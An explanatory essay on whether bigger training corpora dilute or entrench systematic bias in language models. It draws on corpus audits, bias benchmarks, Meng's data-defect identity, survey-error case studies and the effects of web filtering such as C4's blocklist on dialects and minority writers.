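# Whether larger training corpora dilute or entrench systematic bias in language models

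## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large body of existing writing. Along with grammar and facts, it learns patterns such as which pronouns go with which jobs and which adjectives appear beside which nationalities. When such patterns deviate consistently from some standard, researchers call this bias. Since the late 2010s, developers have moved from corpora of billions of words to corpora of trillions, and researchers disagree about how that growth affects bias.

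In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They drew 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

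Suppose a small corpus contains 1,000 sentences that pair "carpenter" with a pronoun, 870 of them masculine. If the developer collects a hundred times as much text, and the new text resembles the old, the larger corpus will contain 100,000 such sentences, about 87,000 of them masculine. Does a model trained on the larger corpus favour "he" less, just as much, or more? And is that bias easier or harder to remove? *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts the usual size of training data between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, so a hundredfold difference is plausible.

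### From text to model

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens; GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257. Common words get a token to themselves and rare words break into several. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and charges a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

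Suppose a text begins "The carpenter put down" and the model gives "his" a probability of 0.8 and "her" 0.1. The loss is 0.22 if the next word in the corpus is "his" and 2.30 if it is "her". After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. The loss formula doesn't distinguish a rule of English from a fact about who gets written about on the web, since both help predict the next token.

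Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and its product a base model. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so a second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI pretrained a family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, then on a further 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then, in a short stage, on long documents. Post-training used example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewards for answers that a program can check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the whole family, so pretraining used about 130 times as much text. The institute also published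 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can see when a bias appears.

Other recent corpora are larger still. The company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and its data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text produced by other models) for the project. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) released 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, about 55% of them English. Most of this material comes from the open web. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 pretraining mix is about 76% Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.04% English Wikipedia.

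### Error, skew and the reference

Some errors in a corpus are random, as when a typo turns "she" into "he" or the reverse. Because these errors have no consistent direction, they tend to cancel out as text accumulates. A systematic bias, or skew, runs in the same direction across much of the corpus, so adding more text of the same kind does not cancel it.

Gender and occupation get most of the attention because they are easy to count, but social bias is only one kind. The corpus for GPT-2 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey in which 43% of those users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative, which is a plausible source of political skew. As an example of cultural skew, the paper reports that seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are US presidents.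 A corpus can also lean towards a falsehood if enough pages repeat it, and this kind of bias, unlike the others, has a fairly clear standard of correctness.

For the rest, somebody has to choose the standard. A claim of bias always compares what the corpus or model does with a reference distribution, the pattern the speaker would count as unbiased. The usual candidates are labour statistics, an even split, and a moral standard such as "a job title should carry no hint of the worker's sex". The choice can change the direction of a skew as well as its size. Suppose 4% of carpenters are women and 13% of the pronouns beside "carpenter" are feminine. The corpus then leans towards women relative to the workforce, but heavily towards men relative to an even split.

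This happens with real data. Thaler and colleagues score an occupation by the distance between the gender shares in the text and the shares in the reference. With two genders this comes down to

score = |p − r|

where p is the female share in the text and r the female share in the reference. Homemaker, against an even split, gets |0.848 − 0.5| = 0.348. Averaged by sector, construction and extraction scores 0.37 in Dolma and healthcare support only 0.01, which looks like near-perfect balance. But women hold most caregiving jobs in the United States, so text that splits healthcare support evenly under-represents them by the standard of the workforce. The low score is a product of the general shortage of women in the corpus.

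Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the Olmo 3 base model write about workers of unstated gender and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2025. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the model made the worker a woman more often than the statistics would predict. A claim that a model's job stories are "biased against women" or "biased towards women" is therefore incomplete unless it states the baseline used for comparison.

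The moral standard is the hardest to define because people hold different ones. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) asked whether a model should reflect the text it learned from or a better world that its makers would like to see. He thought both were legitimate, depending on the use. A historian who uses a model to study old newspapers wants the prejudices left in, and a filter for abusive language has to recognise slurs.

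### Two expectations about scale

Goldberg was answering the best-known argument against trusting in size. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity" that each step in building a web corpus leaves some people out. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in richer countries write more of what is online. The imbalance is sharper on the sites that matter most. Surveys found that 67% of US Reddit users were men, and that women and girls made up only 8.8–15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Harassment drives some groups off the large platforms, and if they set up their own sites, few pages link to them, so a crawler is less likely to find them. Filtering then removes more pages. One widely used corpus dropped every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly sexual ones, which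 removed pornography but also some of the pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other.

The argument has force because each step tends to further reduce the representation of people whom earlier steps had already underrepresented, and a larger crawl sends more text through the same steps. Bender and colleagues also worried that a model can lock in the attitudes of the years its corpus covers while social movements change the language. They also warned of "documentation debt", which arises when a corpus has grown too large for anyone to find out afterwards what is in it.

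Goldberg agreed with much of this but objected to the conclusion that readers would draw. He wrote that the argument shows that size is "not enough", but does not show that size is bad. There would be no reason to expect a large collection of good text to do worse than a small one. That seems right about the diversity argument, which gives reason to expect a skew to persist as a corpus grows, but much weaker reason to expect growth to worsen it.

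The opposing expectation has two parts, which people often conflate. The first is that a larger corpus has broader coverage. A hundred times more text should at least mention more women carpenters and include more dialects and small languages. Gururangan and colleagues write that web archives "offer the promise of more diverse text" than hand-picked collections, though they doubt how much of that diversity remains after filtering.

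The other part concerns how a better model uses its text. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, against what they call the prevailing wisdom that bigger models should be more biased. Weak models rely on shortcuts, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. On a test where that shortcut fails, the largest version of BERT, an early Google language model, beat the smallest by 23 percentage points, and a similar model with more training data beat the standard BERT by 19%. Gender may be a similar shortcut, a crude cue for who "she" refers to that a stronger model can drop once it can follow the sentence. Ali and colleagues add that many fairness measures derive from error rates, so they should improve as errors become rarer. Their own small experiments gave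 mixed results.

However, a stronger learner might learn a skew more exactly instead of shedding it. *Pythia* (2023), a study of models of different sizes trained on identical data, offers conjectures in both directions. Larger models might stereotype less because they capture more complex relations between occupations and pronouns, or their greater capacity might make them learn features of bias more robustly. Both conjectures concern model size, which is a separate variable from corpus size, though developers usually increase the two together.

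Some evidence also suggests that more data can improve coverage without weakening biased associations. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of increasing training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs. Accuracy rose most notably for low-resource languages and performance gaps between groups narrowed, but the association between gender and occupation did not weaken. The result is only suggestive here because these are not pure language models, but if it holds for language models too, each side would be partly right.

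### What "entrenchment" could mean

The pessimistic expectation is usually called entrenchment, a word that covers claims that need different evidence. In the carpenter example, the model trained on the small corpus might continue with "he" 87 times in 100.

- The skew **persists** if the model from the hundredfold corpus still writes "he" about 87 times.
- It **strengthens** if the figure goes up, say to 95.
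- It becomes **harder to remove** if the same correction, applied to both models, moves the second one less.

A falling score does not settle whether a skew has become harder to correct, since a skew that drops from 87 to 80 could still resist correction more than before. Output that is more skewed than the training data is called amplification. It can occur at any corpus size, so a score of 95 does not show that the skew has strengthened if the only comparison is with the corpus.

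"Dilution" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the skewed text becomes a smaller share of the corpus, or that its effect on the model shrinks. If a developer adds only program code, and enough of it to cut the carpenter sentences to a hundredth of their former share, 87% of the pronouns in those sentences are still masculine. Experiments are needed to show whether the model's lean changes at all.

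### How researchers measure bias

The oldest of the common tests use paired sentences. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, both from 2020, give a model two versions of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and record which version gets the higher probability. (StereoSet adds a meaningless third version to check that the model can tell sense from nonsense.) The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped version gets the higher probability, and 50% means no overall preference. Here are six invented pairs, with log-probabilities from an invented model. Numbers closer to zero mean a more probable sentence.

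| Pair (stereotyped / other) | Stereotyped | Other | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter put down his / her hammer | −21.3 | −23.0 | stereotyped |
| The nurse finished her / his shift | −20.1 | −22.4 | stereotyped |
| The engineer checked his / her figures | −24.6 | −25.1 | stereotyped |
| The librarian locked her / his office | −23.8 | −23.2 | other |
| The pilot greeted his / her crew | −22.0 | −22.9 | stereotyped |
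| The receptionist answered her / his phone | −22.5 | −22.4 | other |

The model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in four of the six pairs, so the bias score is 4/6, or 67%. The size of the gap does not affect the score. The carpenter's gap of 1.7 makes "his" about five and a half times as probable as "her", but it counts the same as the receptionist's gap of 0.1. The 50% mark also assumes a particular standard for what counts as unbiased, since a model whose pronouns matched the labour statistics exactly would favour the majority gender in every pair and score 100%.

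In *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models*, Sharma, Anand and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on three successors of BERT and found bias in all of them, though generally less than in BERT. Such comparisons cannot show whether the difference came from data, design or training.

BBQ is a question-answering test in which some texts leave out the information needed to answer. For example, a short text mentions a man and a woman waiting at a garage, and the question is which of them knows nothing about engines. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version supplies the missing fact, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype. A model can therefore fail by guessing from the stereotype when the fact is missing, or by giving the stereotyped answer when the text contradicts it. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023)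 describes a similar experiment, in which four models were given sentences about a doctor and a nurse where "she" or "he" could refer to either. The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When the pronoun was feminine, they were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female occupation.

Open-ended generation comes closest to ordinary use, and it has become more common as assistants have learned to decline obvious trick questions. Gadhia and colleagues gave each version of Olmo 3 an occupation and a level of education, left gender out, and collected 9,600 short narratives. Counting pronouns would not be enough to identify the gender each story assumes, because in a companion set where the prompt did state the gender, 15.9% of the narratives were in the first person and contained no gendered pronoun. The researchers used a second language model to label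 the stories. Its labels matched the stated gender in 90.5% of the companion set, so the labels contain some errors and may also be biased.

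## Why more data removes random error but not a consistent skew

Suppose 70% of a corpus's mentions of an occupation are male and the reference is an even split. Anyone who estimates the male share from a random handful of those mentions will miss 70% by some amount, and the usual size of the miss is the standard error. For a share p and n independent mentions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points at 100 mentions, 0.46 at 10,000 and 0.046 at a million. The gap between 70% and the reference is 20 percentage points at every size.

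A standard formula combines the two kinds of error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the fixed gap of 20 points, and the variance is the square of the standard error. In squared percentage points, the squared bias plus the variance is 400 + 21 at 100 mentions and 400 + 0.002 at a million. Ten thousand times as much text therefore reduces the typical error only from 20.5 points to 20.0. A random sample of about six mentions from an evenly split population would also have a standard error of 20 points, so it would estimate the reference about as accurately as a million mentions from this corpus.

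Mentions in real text are not independent. A novel may refer to the same carpenter as "he" five hundred times, and websites repeat text from other websites. Random error therefore shrinks more slowly than the formula predicts, but the 20-point skew does not change.

### Meng's identity

An agency once asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng which to trust more, a 5% survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answered with an identity that holds for any dataset, random or not:

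sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last factor, σ, is the difficulty of the problem, measured as the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. If every carpenter were a man, σ would be zero and one record would be enough to give the correct share of men. A yes-or-no quantity is hardest to estimate when the population is evenly split, where σ is 0.5.

The middle factor is data quantity, where f is the fraction of the population in the dataset. It is zero for a complete and accurate census and grows without limit as f approaches zero.

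Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, which is the correlation, across the whole population, between a member's value and whether the dataset includes that member. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero because only chance decides who is included. If writers mention men more readily than women, ρ is positive for being male.

Suppose half of a million workers are men, and a corpus mentions 70,000 of the men and 30,000 of the women. Then σ is 0.5, f is 0.1, the quantity term is 3 and ρ is 0.133. Their product is 0.2, a gap of 20 points. If the corpus grows until it mentions 500,000 workers in the same 70/30 proportion, the quantity term falls from 3 to 1, but ρ rises from 0.133 to 0.4, so the product is still 0.2. If ρ had stayed at 0.133, the gap would have shrunk to 6.7 points. Whether a skew survives growth depends on whether the new text selects people in the same way as the old, which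 the identity cannot establish because it is pure algebra.

A very small ρ can still do great damage. Meng converts it into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

With ρ at 0.05, records on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, are worth only 400 random responses. For the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, meaning Trump voters were very slightly less likely to appear in the data. At that level, 2.3 million responses are also worth about 400 random ones. If the vote is evenly divided, the estimate misses by 2.5 points, which is about 76 times the standard error of 0.033 points given by the usual formula. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because collecting more data shrinks the reported standard error without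 removing the bias.

### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of US adults with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, overestimated it by 14 points. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a wave, was off by 4.2 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

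The official counts also contain errors, but allowing for 5% imprecision in them still leaves the Facebook survey off by 14 to 20 points. Its effective sample size in April was below 10. That is consistent with an error this large, because a random sample of about nine people has a standard error of 17 points when the true share is near a half.

The Facebook survey was off partly because it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points and did not weight its answers by education or race. But Household Pulse weighted by both and was still more than ten points off in late May. Weighting by the traits researchers know about does not remove any bias that comes from other traits.

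Later work elsewhere found similar errors. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by an average of 37 points, and one with 2,700 was off by 14. Pooling surveys would help if some were too high and others too low. But in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the benchmark, and 24 of those 29 were too high. Pooling websites has the same problem when most of them are skewed in the same direction.

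Meng's identity covers only the error that comes from who gets into the dataset, because it takes each recorded value as correct. A text corpus can also describe the people in it wrongly, as a good deal of fiction does.

### Why training pushes towards the corpus

So far this is a matter of estimates, and a model also needs some reason to adopt the share it finds in the corpus. The loss function supplies one. Simplify a sentence about the occupation so that the next word is either "he" or "she". If the corpus has "he" with share p and the model gives it probability q, the average loss, or cross-entropy, is

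L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.7, the values in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) are as follows.

| Model's probability of "he" | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability therefore has a loss about 0.082 nats per prediction higher than one that matches the data's 70/30 split. Training removes this excess loss through many small adjustments. If q is the model's probability of "he", each "he" in the corpus pushes the model towards "he" with a force of 1 − q, and each "she" pushes it towards "she" with a force of q. In 100 sentences, a model at 50/50 gets 70 pushes of 0.5 towards "he" and 30 pushes of 0.5 towards "she",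 so it moves towards "he". At 70/30, the pushes total 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7, which are equal, so the model stops moving. Loss also rises if the model goes past 70%, so outputs that are more skewed than the data need a different explanation, which a later section discusses.

On average, each mention favours a 70/30 rule over an even one by the same amount, whatever the size of the corpus, but the evidence accumulates. After 10 mentions in the 70/30 proportion, the 70/30 rule fits the text 2.3 times as well as the even one, and after 100 it fits about 3,700 times as well. A learner that starts with a leaning towards an even split, equal in weight to 100 imaginary mentions, would estimate the larger share at 60% after 100 real mentions and 69.8% after 10,000. For a rarely mentioned occupation, more data of the same kind could therefore strengthen the skew until it matches the corpus, after which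 the skew would persist.

Training may not reach the minimum of the loss, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it should at least make the easy improvements. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on that set would reduce the loss, so training should make that change if the model can easily learn it. In their experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), base models that answered directly had confidence close to their accuracy. Post-trained models often did not, and neither did base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

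In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a related result by scaling a model's probabilities for its likelier outputs up or down and calculating how the loss changes. The slope of the loss equals the mismatch between how often the model produces those outputs and how often they occur in the training text, so wherever a mismatch remains, some rescaling would lower the loss. They add that base models may replicate factual errors in their corpora, the familiar problem of "garbage in, garbage out".

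### Scattered errors and shared ones

To compare random errors with consistent ones, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on a corpus in which each mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%.

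At 86 million parameters, the model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 59.0% of pairs when the errors were random, and in 48.8% when they followed the false rule. Most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the wrong answers were slightly shorter. Larger models, up to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model ranked the false answer above the true one in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, in 90% of pairs. So when an error was consistent, the model's preference depended on how common each rule was, and being true gave no advantage.

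The result has limitations. On the main corpus, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. Models did favor the correct answer over one false rule of a different construction, choosing it 55.6% of the time, and nobody yet knows why. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description. The experiments tested math problems, not stereotypes.

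Even 59% is low if random errors are supposed to cancel, but the errors remain in the model. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on paragraphs from simulated sources, each of which was right about some invented facts and got the rest wrong independently. With 100 sources that were each right about 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The sources' mistakes were spread over so many wrong answers that no single one could outnumber the right answer. When the model instead drew answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed near that of the sources. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that in the simplest case, where a single source sometimes answers at random, a strong enough preference for the most probable answer recovers the correct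 one.

Errors that come from a shared misconception don't cancel out as a corpus grows. If 70% of sources contain the same mistake, that mistake is the most probable answer, and a hundred times as many sources of the same kind will not change that.

Outright gibberish is even less harmful, though for another reason. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed sequences of random tokens into the training text of GPT-2-sized models. When gibberish made up 5% of the corpus, loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%. In their explanation, the errors don't need to cancel, because random strings never occur as openings in clean text, so whatever the model learns about them hardly interferes with its predictions elsewhere.

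### How much balanced text it takes

Dilution does work when the added text has a different share. Suppose a developer adds k times as many mentions as the corpus already has, and the new ones split evenly. The male share becomes

new share = (0.7 + 0.5k) / (1 + k) = 0.5 + 0.2 / (1 + k)

so the gap of 20 points shrinks by a factor of 1 + k.

| Balanced text added, as a multiple of the original | Male share | Cost of predicting 50/50, in nats |
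|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.082 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.020 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 19 | 51% | 0.0002 |

Removing the first ten points of the gap takes little even text, but removing the last few takes a great deal, and no finite amount brings the share to exactly 50%. Text with the opposite skew works faster, and an equal quantity with a 30% male share would cancel the gap. The penalty for an even prediction, shown in the right-hand column, falls faster than the gap does. Halving the gap cuts the penalty to about a quarter, so training pushes much less hard towards a mild skew than towards a strong one.

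"Size" here means the number of times the corpus mentions the occupation. Writing or selecting extra sentences about that occupation is a far more practical way to dilute a skew than making the whole corpus nineteen times larger, which for Trinity Large would mean 323 trillion tokens. Ordinary growth of a corpus dilutes the skew only if the new pages are more balanced than the old ones, which depends on where developers find them.

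### Is a web-scale corpus still a sample?

*Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) quotes an anonymous reviewer's objection that training sets have become so large that they are no longer a sample, but "the entire data universe". If that were true, most of the survey statistics would be irrelevant, because Meng's identity gives zero error for a complete and accurate census.

According to the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a dataset that covers 99% of a population will be almost free of error, even if the selection was somewhat biased. If the population is half men and half women, the worst case is that the missing 1% are all women, which makes the male share of the dataset 50.5%. At 80% coverage, the worst case is 62.5%. The post concludes that big data offers very little protection against biased selection unless coverage is nearly complete.

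Rogers replies that web corpora are nowhere near that point. They would have to contain everything people say and write, and collecting all of that would be impossible in practice, unethical and illegal. Anything less is an unrepresentative sample. Bender and colleagues had already described uneven internet access, and Rogers adds that people are not equally able to defend their privacy and copyright, and that much speech sits inside closed platforms such as Facebook, where crawlers have little access.

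That seems right, but the objection would fail even if a developer did collect everything. A complete collection of novels would show exactly how novelists write about carpenters, but not how many carpenters are women, let alone what a job title ought to suggest. Collecting everything removes the gap between a sample of text and all text, but labour statistics and moral standards lie outside the text. Repetition also has no limit, because writers can keep mentioning the same men indefinitely, whereas a list of workers eventually runs out of men to add.

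The objection does hold when the goal is to study a body of text for its own sake, a use that Goldberg defended and Rogers accepts. The reference is then the corpus itself, so there is no skew.

### Limits of the argument

The 70% figure is an average, but a language model also learns how the figure varies with context. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A model that sees only the previous two words cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it is wrong at least half the time. A modern model sees the whole sentence and can tell. Similarly, an occupation's 70% might be the average of equal numbers of old novels at 90% and recent trade magazines at 50%. A capable model gets a lower loss by writing 90% in the style of the novels and 50% in the style of the magazines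 than by writing 70% everywhere.

If the balanced text added to a corpus has a recognisable style, a model may learn to be balanced in that style and stay skewed in others. Gibberish barely affected the models that Ru and colleagues trained because it was easy to tell apart from real prose, and distinctive balanced text might be ineffective for a similar reason. The mixing formula correctly gives the new average, but it doesn't give the model's behaviour in any particular context.

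Models also generalise, which can help or hurt. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform all its sources if the people who write most about a topic also know it best. That condition is plausible for questions of law but much less so for stereotypes, since the people who write most about a group need not belong to it or know much about it. A model may also infer what a rare occupation is like from similar ones, which spreads a skew to jobs for which the corpus contains almost no evidence.

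The loss argument also applies to predicting one token at a time, following real text. When a model writes at length, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how this makes errors build up over a long passage. A 500-word story can therefore drift away from shares that the model predicts accurately at each step when following corpus text. Post-training also changes the objective, so we can conclude little from the argument about finished assistants.

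A model can represent a stereotype without adopting it as a default. To predict the next line of a sexist character in a play, a model must have learned what such characters say. Rogers discusses proposals to use that knowledge to correct bias, including a method by Schick and colleagues in which a model detects and then reduces bias in its own output. A model can predict prejudiced text well and still continue a neutral sentence even-handedly, provided that neutral sentences in the corpus have even-handed continuations, but many of those about the occupation at 70% do not.

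## How the make-up of a corpus changes as it grows

New pages dilute a skew only if they differ from the pages already in the corpus. Developers download billions of pages and use programs to discard most of them, so the make-up of the corpus depends heavily on what those programs keep.

Suppose a filter keeps a fraction a of the pages by one group of writers and a fraction b of everyone else's. If the odds are the ratio of the group's pages to all other pages, then

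odds after filtering = odds before × a/b

Each further filter multiplies the odds by its own a/b, so small losses compound. A group that keeps 80% of its pages at each of four steps, while everyone else keeps 90%, ends up with about 62% of its original odds. The formula does not depend on the size of the crawl, so a larger crawl with the same mix of pages and the same filters leaves the group's share unchanged.

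### From web page to corpus

A clinic in Manila might have a web page about contraception, mostly in English with a few paragraphs in Tagalog. Before the page can enter a corpus, a crawler has to find it. Bender and colleagues argued that the web over-represents richer countries, and according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an active minority of users writes most of it.

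The best-documented example of a filtered web corpus is C4, which was built from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Its makers applied the list of about 400 "bad" words that Bender and colleagues criticised. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) checked the server locations of 175,000 of its pages and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India and about one in the Philippines, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives because many sites use data centres abroad, so some of the pages hosted in the United States may be Indian or Filipino.

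After the crawl comes language identification, in which a small program estimates the probability that a page is in English. The cut-off was 0.65 for RefinedWeb, a later web corpus, and 0.99 for C4. To see whose pages fail, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, gathered 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They inferred the creators' interests, occupations and countries from those pages, then ran ten common filters on another page from each site. English pages from regions where English is not the main language could fail because the filters assume that a page contains only one language. The Manila page's Tagalog paragraphs therefore put it at risk of removal. Lucy and colleagues started from pages that had already scored above 0.5 for English, so their figures leave out any English pages that scored lower.

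Many developers then apply the rules DeepMind devised for its Gopher model. These reject pages that are too short, repeat themselves, or contain too many symbols or too few common English words. In the same sample, they removed 31% of the pages from East Asian sites and 26% of those from Northern European ones. Differences by subject were much larger. The rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from legal sites, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers but only 16% by counsellors. Shops and designers rely on pictures and product lists, so their pages have little text that can pass these rules.

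Some developers also use a classifier, a program that scores pages by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from US high-school newspapers, because a school's postcode indicates a good deal about the people who live nearby. Across 968 schools, articles scored higher if the area was richer, more urban or better educated. Each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the measured features explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

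Subject and style affected the scores far more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The scores corresponded little to other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. The two studies suggest that filters mostly reject text for its subject and style, and that they disadvantage groups of people to the extent that those groups write about different subjects or in different styles.

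*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) partly defends such filters. It found that they work by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep need not look much like the good examples, so filtering with Wikipedia as the good example does not turn a corpus into an encyclopedia. But it also found that classifiers pick up irrelevant features such as length.

A high quality score is also weak evidence that a page is free of hate speech. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took 5.8 million pages from a late 2020 Common Crawl release and ranked them for quality by how predictable they were to a model trained on Wikipedia. Pages with three or more sexual terms made up 3.1% of the lowest-ranked third and only 0.4% of the highest. For hate speech, one detector flagged 5.7% of the lowest third and 5.8% of the highest. Another flagged 5.1% of the lowest third and 3.5%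 of the highest, but a filter that kept only the highest third would still have kept those flagged pages.

C4's blocklist would probably have removed the Manila page anyway, since the list includes the word "sex". The list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of the corpus before and after each stage.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
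|---|---|---|
| All pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, and many of those were harmless, such as discussions of same-sex marriage.

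A model trained on tweets and census data estimated the dialect of each document. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American Language, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American Language is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and it has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly.

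Developers also delete duplicates, before or after the other filters. None of these audits measured whose text this step removes. It should mostly remove text that is often copied, such as privacy policies and syndicated articles, so it may be the only step that tends to make a corpus more varied. It would remove the clinic's page only if the page copied someone else's leaflet.

### Size and share: African American Language

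If larger crawls diluted the dominance of mainstream English, African American Language should make up a larger share of larger corpora. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured that share in 12 open corpora with the same dialect model. The table lists some of these corpora in order of size. The shares for RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb are estimates from samples.

| Corpus | Documents | Share in African American Language |
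|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |

The share shows no clear trend with corpus size. FineWeb has about 6,000 times as many documents as OpenWebText and the same share. The highest and lowest shares differ by a factor of 200, most likely because of filtering. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that scored as highly educational, while RedPajama-v2 was filtered relatively little. Any effect of size is small compared with the effect of filtering.

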